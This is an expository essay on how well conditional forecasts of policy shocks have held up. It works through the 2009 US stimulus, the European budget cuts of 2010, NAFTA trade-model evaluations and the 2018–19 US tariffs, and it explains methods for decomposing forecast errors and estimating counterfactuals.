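# How accurate forecasts of policy shocks have been, and what that means for economic scenarios about AI

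## What a conditional forecast claims and how it can be checked

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen to an economy if a stated policy or event occurs. Finance ministries, central banks, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and academic economists publish such forecasts ahead of large decisions, such as trade agreements, tariffs, sanctions and budget cuts. Most give the effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, or on prices and jobs. Economists now make such forecasts about artificial intelligence, assuming that some share of work is automated or that a new regulation is introduced.

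Anyone can check an ordinary forecast of next year's inflation by waiting a year. A conditional forecast is harder to check because it compares the economy with the policy and without it, and only one of these happens. The baseline is the path the forecaster expects without the policy. Once the policy is in force, economists have to estimate what would have happened without it, and this later estimate is called the counterfactual. Much of the disagreement over whether forecasters got a tariff or a sanction right is about the counterfactual.

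### "Lower than otherwise"

Suppose an economy would grow by 1.5% a year without a policy, and forecasters expect the policy to leave GDP 4% lower after 15 years than it would otherwise have been. The economy would end the period 25% larger without the policy and 20% larger with it. Average growth would slip from 1.5% to about 1.2% a year, a change that is hard to detect among all the other things that affect growth. Someone who read the forecast as "GDP will fall by 4%" would see 15 years of growth and wrongly conclude that the forecasters had failed.

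Whether a loss causes a recession depends as much on how fast it arrives as on its size. If the same 4% loss arrived within a single year, growth of 1.5% would become a fall of about 2.6%, a deep recession. Forecasting a recession from a long-run estimate therefore requires an additional claim about timing, which forecasters made for Britain before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

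The 4% in this example is a level effect, meaning that GDP moves to a lower path and then grows as fast as before. A growth effect changes the rate itself, so the gap keeps widening. If growth stayed at 1.2% instead of 1.5% for good, GDP would be about 4% lower after 15 years and more than 8% lower after 30. The two claims are almost impossible to tell apart in the data over the first 15 years, but they imply very different losses for the next generation. Some level effects are temporary. The Council of Economic Advisers (2014) estimated in *The Economic Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* that the US stimulus of 2009 raised GDP by 2 to 2.5% from late 2009 to mid-2011. Such an effect adds to growth while it builds up and subtracts from growth while it fades, even if the policy never did any harm.

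### The models behind the numbers

Forecasts of trade policy usually start from a gravity model, a statistical model that explains trade between two countries by the size of their economies, the distance between them and the barriers to trade. Economists estimate from past data how much more two countries trade when a barrier is lower, then use that estimate to predict how trade would change if the barrier changed. To estimate the effect on income, most studies use a general equilibrium model, in which prices, wages and output in all markets adjust together. Modellers fit it to a base year's trade flows, change a tariff, solve for the new prices at which supply equals demand in every market, and compare the result with the base year. The forecast is normally a long-run change in the level of trade or income, with no date by which it should occur.

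In a standard version of these models, the predicted change in welfare depends only on existing trade flows and the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly trade responds to its cost (Sanders 2026, *Measurement Error and Counterfactuals in Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models*). Even the trade flows are uncertain, because exporting and importing countries often record different values for the same shipments. When Sanders allowed for such errors in a study of China's entry into the World Trade Organization, the ranges around the estimated welfare effects were substantially wider than those the original study had published. These wider ranges still assume that the model is correct, so they leave out uncertainty about the model itself, which may be larger.

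Forecasters use dynamic macroeconomic models to predict recessions and inflation. These models track spending, hiring, prices and interest rates quarter by quarter, and their results depend heavily on what the central bank does. A budget cut reduces output much less when the central bank offsets it with lower interest rates than when it cannot. Economists often summarize such a model's results as a fiscal multiplier, the change in GDP for each dollar of change in government spending or taxes.

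A much shorter route rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an economy whose markets work efficiently, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by the size of the gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry's sales equal 3% of GDP and it becomes 10% more productive, output rises by about 0.3%. The same first-order arithmetic serves for a lost input or an automated task:

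effect on output ≈ share of the economy touched × size of the change

The share itself moves when the change is large. Suppose firms spend 4% of GDP on a fuel and lose 10% of the supply. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.4% of GDP. But if firms can hardly do without the fuel, its price jumps, and the share may double to 8% by the time the full 10% is lost. The average share over the decline is then 6%, and the loss is 0.6%. How far the share moves depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily users replace one input or good with another when its relative price rises. Arithmetic based on the old share can also exaggerate the benefit of a large gain, because a good's share of spending shrinks when it becomes cheap and buyers have little use for more of it.

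All four approaches take their key numbers from the past. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected that this is an unreliable way to judge a new policy, because people adapt their behaviour to the policy they expect, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies most strongly to policies very different from earlier ones, which are also the policies governments most want forecasts for.

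### Four sources of error

A forecast may miss for reasons that have little to do with its model of the policy. The forecast can be written as b̂ + f̂(p̂, r̂), where b̂ is the baseline, p̂ is the policy the forecaster assumes, r̂ is the assumed reaction of central banks and governments, and f̂ is the forecaster's estimate of how the economy responds to the policy and the reaction together. The same letters without hats stand for what was true, so the outcome is b + f(p, r). The miss, outcome minus forecast, is the sum of four parts.

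| Part of the miss | Expression | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | b − b̂ | events unrelated to the policy |
| Condition error | f(p, r̂) − f(p̂, r̂) | a policy of different size, timing or coverage |
| Reaction error | f(p, r) − f(p, r̂) | a different response by authorities |
| Response error | f(p̂, r̂) − f̂(p̂, r̂) | a wrong model of firms, households and markets |

For example, suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2% without a tariff, assumes a tariff of 20 percentage points, and estimates that each point lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points. The forecast is 2 − 2 = 0%. The government then imposes a tariff of only 10 points, each point actually lowers growth by 0.08 percentage points, and the economy would have grown by 2.8% without any tariff. Actual growth is 2.8 − 0.8 = 2%. The central bank does what the forecaster assumed, so the reaction error is zero.

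The baseline accounts for 0.8 points of the 2-point miss. Another 0.8 is condition error, because the tariff was 10 points instead of 20 and each point actually reduced growth by 0.08 points. The remaining 0.4 is response error, because a 20-point tariff would have reduced growth by 1.6 points and the forecaster said 2. The forecaster therefore overestimated the tariff's effect per point by a quarter. A critic who saw only the headline would miss this and say that the forecaster predicted stagnation and got healthy growth.

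The errors can also cancel out. If the baseline had been 0.8% instead of 2.8%, growth would have been exactly zero, as forecast, even though the tariff and the cost per point were still wrong. A correct forecast is therefore no better evidence for a model than a missed one is against it until someone has measured each error separately.

The split above values the change in policy using the true effect per point. If we use the forecaster's own estimate of 0.1 instead, the smaller tariff accounts for 1.0 point and the response for the remaining 0.2. Both methods are valid. The first tests whether the forecast would have come true if its condition had held, which is what a conditional forecast claims. The second is easier because it only requires rerunning the forecaster's model with the policy that governments actually adopted.

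Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, take that second route. They study statistical models that predict several economic series from their past values, using the example of an inflation forecast that assumes a path for the interest rate. They point out that the errors of such a forecast reflect both the quality of the model and the quality of the assumed path. So they enter the path that interest rates actually took and test the remaining error. In the tariff example, this means entering 10 points, which gives a forecast of 1% and a miss of 1 point, all of it due to the baseline and the response. The procedure tests the model's ability to produce good conditional forecasts, not any particular published forecast. Clark and McCracken also stress that a model that forecasts well in ordinary use may still forecast badly under a condition.

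Central bank forecasts are harder to check, because they have often assumed an interest-rate path that the bank does not expect. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, built a test for such forecasts. They assume that the gap between the conditional forecast and the bank's true expectation is proportional to the gap between the assumed and the expected interest rates. In the simplest version, they take the expected rates from futures markets. They then test whether, after allowing for those gaps, information the bank had at the time predicts its forecast errors. They found some evidence that forecasts by the US Federal Reserve's staff and the Bank of England did not use all the available information. But they conclude that the test needs strong assumptions and has little power, so a bank could forecast poorly for years before anyone noticed.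 Forecasts of a trade war or a sanctions package are even harder to check, because each is made only once, while central banks publish forecasts every quarter.

### Estimating the path not taken

The simplest counterfactual is the last forecast made before the policy shock. It requires little work, and nobody can adjust it afterwards to suit a conclusion. But using it counts the whole baseline error as an effect of the policy, including error caused by later surprises such as a pandemic or a good harvest. It also fails if forecasters expected the policy, because their last forecast then already includes part of the effect.

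Synthetic control uses other countries to remove some of those surprises. The economist looks for a weighted mix of countries that tracked the affected country closely before the event, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. After the event, the mix serves as the counterfactual, and the gap between it and the affected country is the estimated effect. *Confrontation with the West and Long-Run Economic and Institutional Outcomes* (2026), a study of Iran, builds its synthetic Iranian GDP mostly from Indonesia, Jordan and Vietnam, with a smaller weight on Turkey. For Iran's non-oil exports, the best match is a different group that includes Bulgaria, Malaysia, Serbia and Morocco.

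A shock that hits all these countries alike drops out of the comparison, which is the method's main advantage over an old forecast, but a shock that hits only the affected country stays in. The gap also includes the effects of whatever the authorities did in response, so the method estimates f(p, r) as a whole and cannot separate the effect of the tariff from that of the interest-rate cut that followed it. The results are sensitive to which countries are included, as *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026) notes in its review of estimates of the euro's effect on its members' growth. Abadie, who helped invent the method, warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021) that routine applications that ignore the context can mislead.

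Spillover is the most serious difficulty with large policy shocks. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026) notes that a country the policy also affects is no longer a credible comparison, even if it matched the treated country perfectly beforehand. When one large economy imposes a tariff on nearly all its partners, few unaffected countries are left for comparison.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in strongly exposed firms, regions or products with the change in weakly exposed ones in the same country. With thousands of firms the estimates can be very precise, and anything that affects all firms equally cancels out. But the policy itself may affect every firm through wages, the exchange rate, interest rates or general demand, and the estimate leaves out these shared effects too. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

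Moll, in *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, sets the problem out in two lines of algebra. Let x be the exposure of a region, X the average exposure of all regions, and y a region's output:

y = α + βx + γX + other influences

Average output across all regions changes by (β + γ) for each unit of X. But X is the same for every region in a given year, so comparing regions can only recover β. Suppose a tariff fully exposes half the regions and does not expose the rest, so that X is 0.5, and let β be −2. If γ is −1, output falls by 2.5% in exposed regions and by 0.5% elsewhere, an average loss of 1.5%. If γ is +2, because workers and orders move to the unexposed regions, output falls by 1% in exposed regions and rises by 1% elsewhere, so average output does not change. The difference between exposed and unexposed regions is 2 points in both cases. Multiplying it by average exposure gives an estimated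 loss of 1%, when the actual loss is 1.5% in the first case and zero in the second.

Adding more firms does not solve this problem. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026) shows that when economists estimate the common effect from national data, its precision improves only with the number of periods they observe. Other remedies use outside information. Wolf (2023), in *The Missing Intercept*, studies the cheques that the US government sent to households in 2008, and proves that under certain conditions an extra dollar of private spending has the same economy-wide effects as an extra dollar of government spending. Past estimates of the fiscal multiplier can then supply the missing intercept. Since many of them are around one, Wolf concludes that the intercept was close to zero in that case, though most plausible departures from the conditions would make the method overstate the total effect. Matthes,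 Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, estimate the common and local effects together, and point out that the usual comparison also leaves out policy responses. Moll guesses that no general solution exists.

### One country: the US stimulus of 2009

In January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, two economists on the incoming Obama team, published a chart projecting US unemployment with and without a stimulus of roughly the size then under discussion. They projected that unemployment at the end of 2010 would be about 7.0% with the stimulus and about 8.8% without it. The chart became notorious because unemployment peaked at 10.0%. Feyrer and Sacerdote (2011) observe in *Did the Stimulus Stimulate?* that unemployment rose even faster than the chart projected without a stimulus.

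Opponents took this as proof of failure. *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010), a congressional handout, compared the 10% rate with the promise of three to four million jobs. Supporters drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Bivens (2012), an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, told Congress that the stimulus had worked roughly as advertised and had kept unemployment from approaching 12%. The unemployment rate cannot show which side was right, because it combines a baseline with the effect of the policy. A Senate Finance Committee (2010) chart puts the rate at 9.6% in August 2010. Without the stimulus, it would have been about 11.4% if the stimulus was already lowering it by the 1.8 points that Romer and Bernstein expected by the end of the year, or the same 9.6% if the stimulus had no effect.

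Timing can partly separate errors in the baseline from errors in the predicted response to a policy. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, private forecasters in December 2008 expected unemployment of 7.3% in the first quarter of 2009, but it was 8.3%. President Obama signed the stimulus on 17 February and the first enhanced payments to the states went out on 13 March, so the policy can have caused hardly any of that one-point difference. For the second quarter, the forecast was 7.7% and the outcome 9.3%. The Council was defending its own administration's record, but these figures come from a published survey and official statistics. They are good evidence of a large baseline error, but they don't show whether the predicted response was right, since a stimulus with half or twice the expected effect could have followed the same bad start.

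Later evaluations often did little to close that gap. Feyrer and Sacerdote complain that most of them reran the original kind of model with and without the stimulus and reported the difference. One well-known study of this type found that the stimulus had held unemployment down by about 1.5 percentage points, but the same method could have produced that estimate before the money was spent. Studies that concluded the stimulus had failed often had the same fault.

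Feyrer and Sacerdote compared states instead. The worst-hit states might have received more money, so Feyrer and Sacerdote used only the part of the spending associated with the seniority of a state's members in the House of Representatives, which has little to do with local unemployment. They found one extra job for every $170,000 spent, while a second method, based on the timing of payments, gave about $400,000 per job. Together these results imply multipliers between 0.5 and 1.0. That is somewhat below what the administration had assumed, though its figures lay well within the estimates' margin of error. Grants for education seemed to create no jobs, and without them the multiplier was about 2. The missing intercept problem applies in full to these estimates. Money spent in Ohio on equipment from Texas, for example, creates jobs that a comparison of states does not credit to the stimulus,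 so Feyrer and Sacerdote regard their estimates as lower bounds. Their argument about the sign of γ is reasonable, but they did not measure γ itself.

The Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009), which came out two weeks before the law, had objected for a different reason. It argued that the multipliers came from historical data and that the current environment was far different from the one that had produced them. This objection is fair and resembles the Lucas critique, but it does not show whether the forecast would be too high or too low. Interest rates were already near zero and the Federal Reserve had no reason to raise them against a stimulus, so the true multiplier could well have been larger than in the past.

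### Many countries: the budget cuts of 2010

Europe provided a test of that possibility in early 2010, when many governments announced budget cuts of very different sizes at the same time. In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, Blanchard and Leigh (2013) took the IMF's April 2010 forecasts for 26 European economies and computed each forecast error as actual growth over 2010 and 2011 minus forecast growth. They then regressed these errors on the budget cuts that the IMF expected over the same two years, measured as the change in the budget balance after removing the effects of the business cycle. If the forecasters had used the right multipliers, the size of the expected cuts should not have predicted the errors, and the slope of the regression should have been zero.

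The slope was −1.095, with a standard error of about 0.25. For every 1% of GDP in planned cuts, output came in about 1% below forecast. The slope estimates how far the actual multiplier exceeded the one forecasters had assumed, not the multiplier itself. A large forecasting model contains no single multiplier, so Blanchard and Leigh could only infer the assumed one. They make a reasonable case that it was about 0.5, which puts the actual multiplier well above 1.

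Comparing 26 countries makes it possible to separate errors about the effect of the planned cuts from other surprises, which the American chart did not allow. A surprise that hit all of Europe changes the regression's constant but not its slope. National surprises make the slope less precise but don't bias it, provided they are unrelated to the planned cuts. Tests of the models used for the North American Free Trade Agreement similarly compare predictions across industries, but a single country's departure from a trading bloc provides no such comparison.

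Blanchard and Leigh also checked for condition error. Governments that planned deep cuts might have cut even more than they announced, which would make a correct multiplier look too small. But on average, each planned point of cuts went with 1.06 points of actual cuts, and allowing for the difference moved the slope only to −1.04. Reaction error is harder to rule out. Forecasters who used a multiplier from normal times were implicitly assuming the interest-rate cuts that normally soften a budget squeeze, and in 2010 central banks had almost no room to cut rates. Investment, which depends on interest rates, fell short of forecast by 2.7% for each point of planned cuts, against 0.8% for household consumption. Some of the apparent error about firms and households was therefore probably an error about what central banks could do. The slope was practically zero for 14 emerging economies in 2010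 and for Europe in the decade before the crisis, which is consistent with this explanation.

The critics focused on the condition that other surprises be unrelated to the cuts, because the countries planning the deepest cuts also had the worst debt troubles. According to a VoxEU column by two economists at CPB, the Dutch government's forecasting bureau, researchers at the OECD found that the result depended on including Greece. The OECD researchers thought a better explanation was the forecasters' assumption that the euro crisis would fade and government bond yields would fall. Blanchard and Leigh's own figures weaken this objection but don't rule it out. Without Greece and Germany, which had the two largest policy changes, the slope shrinks to −0.78 but remains statistically significant. Controlling for government debt, or for the early-2010 price of insurance against default, changes the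 slope little.

Controlling for later changes in borrowing costs is more doubtful, they argue, because weak growth itself pushes up borrowing costs. When they did so anyway, the slope was −0.84. An article in Economia e Politica tested a rival explanation by the economists Alesina, Favero and Giavazzi. With interest rates added, it found a slope of 0.81 in absolute size, still significant. Forecasters seem to have underestimated the damage from budget cuts in those years, though perhaps by somewhat less than the headline 1.1.

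With revised data, the CPB economists found an even larger slope for 2010–11, but slopes close to zero for 2013–14 and 2014–15. European economies still had plenty of idle capacity in those later years, so the economists suggest that the IMF's forecasters may have learned from their earlier errors.

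## Trade models put to the test, from the 1980s to the 2018–19 trade war

Economists have tested trade models by comparing forecasts with outcomes across industries, much as Blanchard and Leigh did across countries. A model of Spain's entry into the European Community did well, but the forecasts from models of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) were almost unrelated to what happened in individual industries. Later work on the US tariffs of 2018 and 2019 suggests that this test is harder than it looks, because industries also change for reasons other than trade policy.

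### What goes in and what comes out

Campos, Reggio and Timini (2024), in *ge_gravity2*, describe a program that solves a large family of general equilibrium trade models. The user supplies a table of trade between every pair of countries, the change in trade costs for each pair, and two elasticities. The program works entirely in ratios of new values to old ones. For trade from one country to another, the central equation is

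new trade ÷ old trade = (c × p ÷ P)^(−θ) × E

Here c is the ratio of the new trade cost to the old one, and p, P and E are the same ratios for the seller's price, the buyer's overall price level and the buyer's total spending. θ is the trade elasticity. If an agreement cuts the cost of trade by 5% and nothing else changes, an elasticity of 4 gives 0.95^(−4) = 1.23, so trade grows by 23%.

But new orders also raise prices and incomes in the exporting country, cheaper imports lower the price level in the importing country, and producers elsewhere lose sales. The program adjusts prices repeatedly until supply equals demand in every market, then gives the new prices, trade flows, output and welfare for every country.

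In the simplest version, the change in welfare depends on the home share, which is the part of a country's spending that goes on its own goods:

new welfare ÷ old welfare = (new home share ÷ old home share)^(−1/θ)

If the home share falls from 90% to 88%, welfare rises by 0.45% with an elasticity of 5 and by 2.3% with an elasticity of 1. The gain is larger at the lower elasticity because foreign goods are then poor substitutes for domestic ones, so people who switch to them must have gained a lot. Economists still disagree about which value is right. *The long and short run of trade elasticities* (2023) puts the elasticity at around 1, which implies large gains from trade. The elasticity matters most when economists infer the gain from a shift towards imports that has already happened. It matters less in a forecast, because a low value also reduces the predicted shift.

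Firms also buy from each other. If half of all production costs go on intermediate goods, the gain of 0.45% doubles to 0.9%, because cheaper inputs lower the price of other firms' inputs. Larger models track these links industry by industry. NBER's *Quantitative Trade Policy in a Changing World* describes one that gives each industry its own trade costs and uses input-output tables to record what it buys from every other industry. In such a model, a cut in the steel tariff also lowers car makers' costs.

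Modellers fit the model to its base year by constructing artificial households, a government and a foreign sector that make the same transactions as the real ones. *Social accounting matrices and applied general equilibrium models* explains this method using Spain as an example. A model set up this way fits the base year whatever its elasticities are, so only a later change can provide evidence that it will respond correctly to a new policy.

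### Spain in 1986 and NAFTA

Spain joined the European Community in 1986 and reformed its taxes at the same time. Timothy Kehoe, Clemente Polo and Ferran Sancho belonged to a team that had modelled the reform in 1985 and 1986. Their 1995 paper, *An Evaluation of the Performance of an Applied General Equilibrium Model*, compared the model's results with data for 1985 to 1987. They found that the model had predicted changes in relative prices and resource allocation well, particularly once they added the other shocks that hit Spain in 1986.

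Adding those shocks makes the comparison fairer by removing much of the baseline error, but it also makes a good fit harder to interpret. The price of oil collapsed in 1986, and part of a model's fit can come from responding correctly to that collapse, even if it gets the effects of taxes wrong. The evaluators were also judging their own work. Still, the Spanish case shows that a model of this kind can get the direction of many price changes right.

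NAFTA, which took effect in 1994 and removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico, was a harder test. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) examined three of the most prominent models and found that they had drastically underestimated the effect on trade and missed much of the pattern across industries.

*Using the New Products Margin to Predict the Industry-Level Impact of Trade* (Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl, 2013) repeated the exercise with data up to 2009. It focused on the model by Drusilla Brown, Alan Deardorff and Robert Stern, which covered 23 industries and all six directions of trade among the three countries. The table gives a few of the model's 138 predictions, including some of the worst. Growth is the change in exports from 1989 to 2009 relative to the exporting country's GDP.

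| Exports | Industry | Predicted growth (%) | Actual growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada to US | Clothing | 45 | 50 |
| Canada to US | Chemicals | −3 | 100 |
| Canada to US | Transport equipment | 11 | −44 |
| Mexico to US | Clothing | 19 | 449 |
| Mexico to US | Electrical machinery | 178 | 47 |
| US to Canada | Textiles | 44 | −36 |
| US to Mexico | Chemicals | −8 | 208 |

Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl then calculated the correlation between predicted and actual growth, giving more weight to industries with more trade in 1989. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model predicted the relative growth of industries exactly, even if it got the overall size wrong. The last column of the next table shows how well a much simpler predictor did. That predictor is the share of each industry's exports that came from goods the two countries had barely traded before.

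| Exports | Correlation, Brown–Deardorff–Stern model | Correlation, share of barely traded goods |
|---|---|---|
| Canada to US | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Canada to Mexico | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Mexico to US | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| Mexico to Canada | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| US to Canada | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| US to Mexico | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| Weighted average | 0.00 | 0.39 |

Two other well-known models did little better. David Cox and Richard Harris's model of Canada had correlations of 0.06 for exports and 0.04 for imports. Horacio Sobarzo's model of Mexico did better on Mexican exports to its two partners, with a correlation of 0.43, but had −0.12 for imports. Even its export forecasts were far too small. Exports from an industry for which it predicted no growth typically grew by about 80% more than Mexican GDP.

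To find the barely traded goods, Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl sorted 1,836 products by the value of trade at the start of the period and counted up from the smallest until they reached 10% of total trade. These goods mattered in Canada's chemical industry, where they included 296 of 318 products and made up 38% of exports to the United States in 1989. Over the next 20 years, exports of these barely traded chemicals grew by 187% relative to Canadian GDP, while exports of the other chemicals grew by 47%. Exports of sulphonamides, a class of drugs, grew by more than 3,400%.

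The models could not produce such growth. They multiplied existing trade by some factor, as in the equation above, so a product that started at zero stayed at zero and a tiny flow remained small. They also assumed that exporting has no fixed costs. In practice, a firm has to find distributors and customers before it sells anything abroad, and a lower tariff may make that effort worthwhile for the first time. If this explanation is right, the NAFTA forecasts contained a response error that better tariff data would not have corrected.

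With an average correlation of 0.39, the simple predictor explains only about 15% of the variation across industries, and for Mexican exports in Sobarzo's classification the correlation was 0.04. Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl also developed it after the NAFTA data were available, so their forecasts for the US–Korea agreement of 2012 are a fairer test. Those forecasts, based on 2005 trade, range from a fall of about 4% relative to GDP for Korean tobacco exports to the United States to a rise of 157% for industries that consist entirely of barely traded goods.

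Kehoe judged trade theory in particular by the Spanish and North American results together. According to a Dallas Fed summary of a keynote speech, he argued that general equilibrium models can do a good job but that economists do not understand international trade well.

### How a bad trade forecast can give a good welfare forecast

The same models also forecast how much better off each country would be. Kehoe and Kehoe reviewed the work of four teams in *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*. Across the teams, the expected gains were 2 to 5% of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States and nothing noticeable for Canada.

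Using a model of many industries and their input-output links, Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro estimated in 2015 that NAFTA's tariff cuts had raised welfare by 1.31% in Mexico and 0.08% in the United States, and had lowered it by 0.06% in Canada. The US and Canadian estimates are close to the early forecasts, which seems odd given how wrong the early models were about trade flows.

Simple arithmetic largely explains how a model can be badly wrong about trade and still be right that the effect on welfare is small. Suppose a country's imports from its partner equal 1% of its GDP and face a 4% tariff. Removing the tariff saves buyers 4% on what they already import, but the government loses the same amount in revenue, so the net gain comes from the additional imports. Buyers value these at between 0 and 4% more than they cost the country, or 2% on average. If imports double, the gain is 2%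 of 1%, or 0.02% of GDP. A model that expected imports to grow by only 10% would have forecast a gain of 0.002%. Its forecasts of import growth and the welfare gain would both have been too low by a factor of ten, but it would have been right to predict almost no effect on welfare.

Large errors can also cancel out across industries. If a model predicts too much growth in machinery imports and too little in clothing imports, its forecast of total imports may still be about right. A small welfare effect for the United States was therefore a fairly safe forecast, since it depended mainly on trade with Mexico being small relative to American GDP and on initial tariffs being low.

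Mexico traded far more with its neighbours relative to its size, so the same mistakes could have mattered there. A model that leaves out new products also leaves out whatever people gain from them. In *Improving the Analysis of Trade Policy* (Minneapolis Fed, 2018), Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach find that the standard model systematically predicts too little trade growth, and in the wrong industries. They suggest that adding barely traded goods would also raise the forecast gains from liberalization. Kehoe also concluded that models must account for changes in productivity to explain what happens to the whole economy. The early forecasts for Mexico could therefore have been wrong about both trade and welfare, in either direction.

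Caliendo and Parro's estimates cannot settle this, because they come from a model that used the actual tariff changes. Using the actual changes removes the condition error but, as with the reruns of the stimulus models, does not test the predicted response to those changes.

### Who paid the tariffs of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 the United States raised tariffs on solar panels, washing machines, steel and aluminium, and then on a large part of its imports from China. China and several other partners retaliated. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) calculate in *Tariffs in 2025* that the average applied tariff, meaning duties collected divided by the value of imports, rose from 1.4% in 2017 to 3.0% by December 2019. Relative to GDP, the extra tax was about the same as the one that followed the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. The average tariff rose by 5 points then, but imports were only 2.7% of GDP in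 1930, compared with 11% in 2018.

Such a tariff can help or hurt the country that imposes it, depending largely on how much foreign exporters cut their prices. Suppose a country imports 100 machines at $100 each and then imposes a $20 tariff on each. If exporters keep their price, buyers pay $120 and perhaps buy only 70 machines. Buyers lose $1,400 in tariffs and about $300 in value on the machines they give up. The government collects the $1,400, so the country loses about $300. If exporters cut their price to $90, buyers pay $110 and might buy 85 machines. Buyers lose about $925, the government collects $1,700, and the country gains about $775 at the exporters' expense.

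Pass-through is the share of the tariff added to the price importers pay, which is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. Standard trade models usually imply pass-through below 100% for a country as large as the United States, because its tariffs reduce world demand for the goods it taxes.

Pablo Fajgelbaum, Pinelopi Goldberg, Patrick Kennedy and Amit Khandelwal measured the actual response in a 2020 study. Within narrow product categories, they compared the prices of goods from China with those of the same goods from other countries. Exporters' pre-duty prices did not fall, so pass-through at the border was practically complete. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein reached the same conclusion. For the 2025 tariffs, Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that pass-through was 90%.

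This was a clear response error in models that expected foreigners to absorb much of the tariff. But comparing taxed with untaxed goods cannot capture effects shared by both, which is the missing intercept problem. If the tariffs raised American wages relative to foreign ones, for example, every American export would have become more expensive for foreign buyers, who would then have borne part of the burden. Fajgelbaum's team used a general equilibrium model to estimate these shared effects.

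*The Return to Protectionism* (Fajgelbaum et al., 2020) estimated that American buyers of imports lost $51 billion, or 0.27% of GDP. Tariff revenue and higher incomes for domestic producers offset most of this, leaving a net loss of $7.2 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. Amiti, Redding and Weinstein's estimate for 2018 was $8.2 billion, but the two figures are close largely by accident. Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, point out that only the $7.2 billion includes the harm from foreign retaliation. Without retaliation, the general equilibrium model behind that figure gives a gain of $0.5 billion, because American wages rise and push up the prices of American exports. Amiti, Redding and Weinstein's simpler framework leaves out this adjustment.

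Some forecasts made during the trade war were much gloomier. *US-China Trade War* (Robinson and Thierfelder, 2019) predicted losses for both countries and gains for others, as trade models usually do when two countries tax each other's goods. The IMF also counted the effects of uncertainty on business investment. In October 2018 it cut its forecast for US growth in 2019 from 2.7% to 2.5%, citing the tariffs. A year later its head, Kristalina Georgieva, put the cumulative loss from trade conflicts at about 0.8% of world output by 2020.

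These forecasts are almost impossible to check. US growth in 2019 was 2.3% on the first official estimate, 0.2 points below the lowered forecast, but a miss of that size is well within the normal baseline error for a growth forecast. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates three times that year, so a reaction error may hide part of the damage. The pandemic made the 2020 figure useless as a test. The 0.04% figure doesn't contradict the IMF's 0.8%, because the first is a change in American real income in a model without uncertainty and the second is a change in world output.

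### Testing the predicted response

Thousands of individual prices test a model better than a single growth rate does. Adão and colleagues took the model that Fajgelbaum's team had used and compared its predictions with actual changes in 24,193 outcomes between early 2018 and early 2019. The outcomes were export prices, import prices including duty, and tariff revenues, each by product and country. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.04, so the model failed by the standard that Kehoe had applied to NAFTA.

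Adão and colleagues argue that this standard confuses two questions. A low correlation shows that the model is a poor forecast of everything that happened to prices. It does not show that the model is wrong about what the tariffs did. When a model is exactly right about the policy, and other events are unrelated to the policy's effects, the correlation is

1 ÷ √(1 + variance of other events' effects ÷ variance of the policy's effects)

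A perfect model would therefore produce a correlation of 0.04 if other events accounted for about 600 times as much variation as the tariffs, which is plausible for the prices of individual products over a year. In simulations, Adão and colleagues even found cases where the correlation rose as the model got worse. If tariffs have larger effects than the model assumes, they explain more of what happens, so the model's predictions correlate better with the data even though they are too small.

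Their own test uses only the part of each outcome that the model doesn't explain. If the model is right about the tariffs, this remainder comes from other events and should be unrelated to the tariffs. Suppose a 20% tariff hits one group of products but not another, and the model predicts price rises of 20% and zero. If prices actually rise by 23% and 3%, the remainder is 3 points in both groups and the model passes. If they rise by 15% and 3%, the remainder is −5 points for the taxed goods and +3 for the rest, so the model has overstated the effect. With enough products, such a gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

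The test statistic is the average of

exposure to the tariffs × (actual change − predicted change)

over all outcomes, where exposure has an average of zero. Adão and colleagues measure exposure with the model itself, including the indirect effects of each tariff on other products. They also weight the outcomes by their importance for welfare. In a model where tariffs are the only distortion in the domestic economy, a country gains when its export prices rise, loses when the prices it pays for imports rise, and gains from tariff revenue, each in proportion to the trade involved. With these weights, and if the model has the relative effects of different tariffs right, the statistic estimates the average error in the welfare forecast.

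The estimated error was 0.15% of GDP, with a standard error of 0.23. The positive sign means that the model may have been slightly too pessimistic, but chance could easily produce an error of this size. The test could detect some bad models, since it rejected versions with different elasticities, especially for foreign demand for American goods. Fajgelbaum's team had estimated their model from the same tariffs, which might have guaranteed a pass, but Adão and colleagues checked and found almost no overlap between what the estimation and the test used.

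The model was less accurate on separate outcomes. Export prices responded to the tariffs about as predicted, but import prices and tariff revenues differed from the predictions, and the test could reject some of these predictions individually. This may be partly because the model assumed importers paid the full tariff rate set by law. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal cite an estimate that about 15% of the targeted imports were exempt, which would lower both the price importers paid and the revenue the government collected. These two errors affect welfare in opposite directions and with equal weight, so they largely cancel out, and the welfare forecast could pass the test even though the model was wrong about both.

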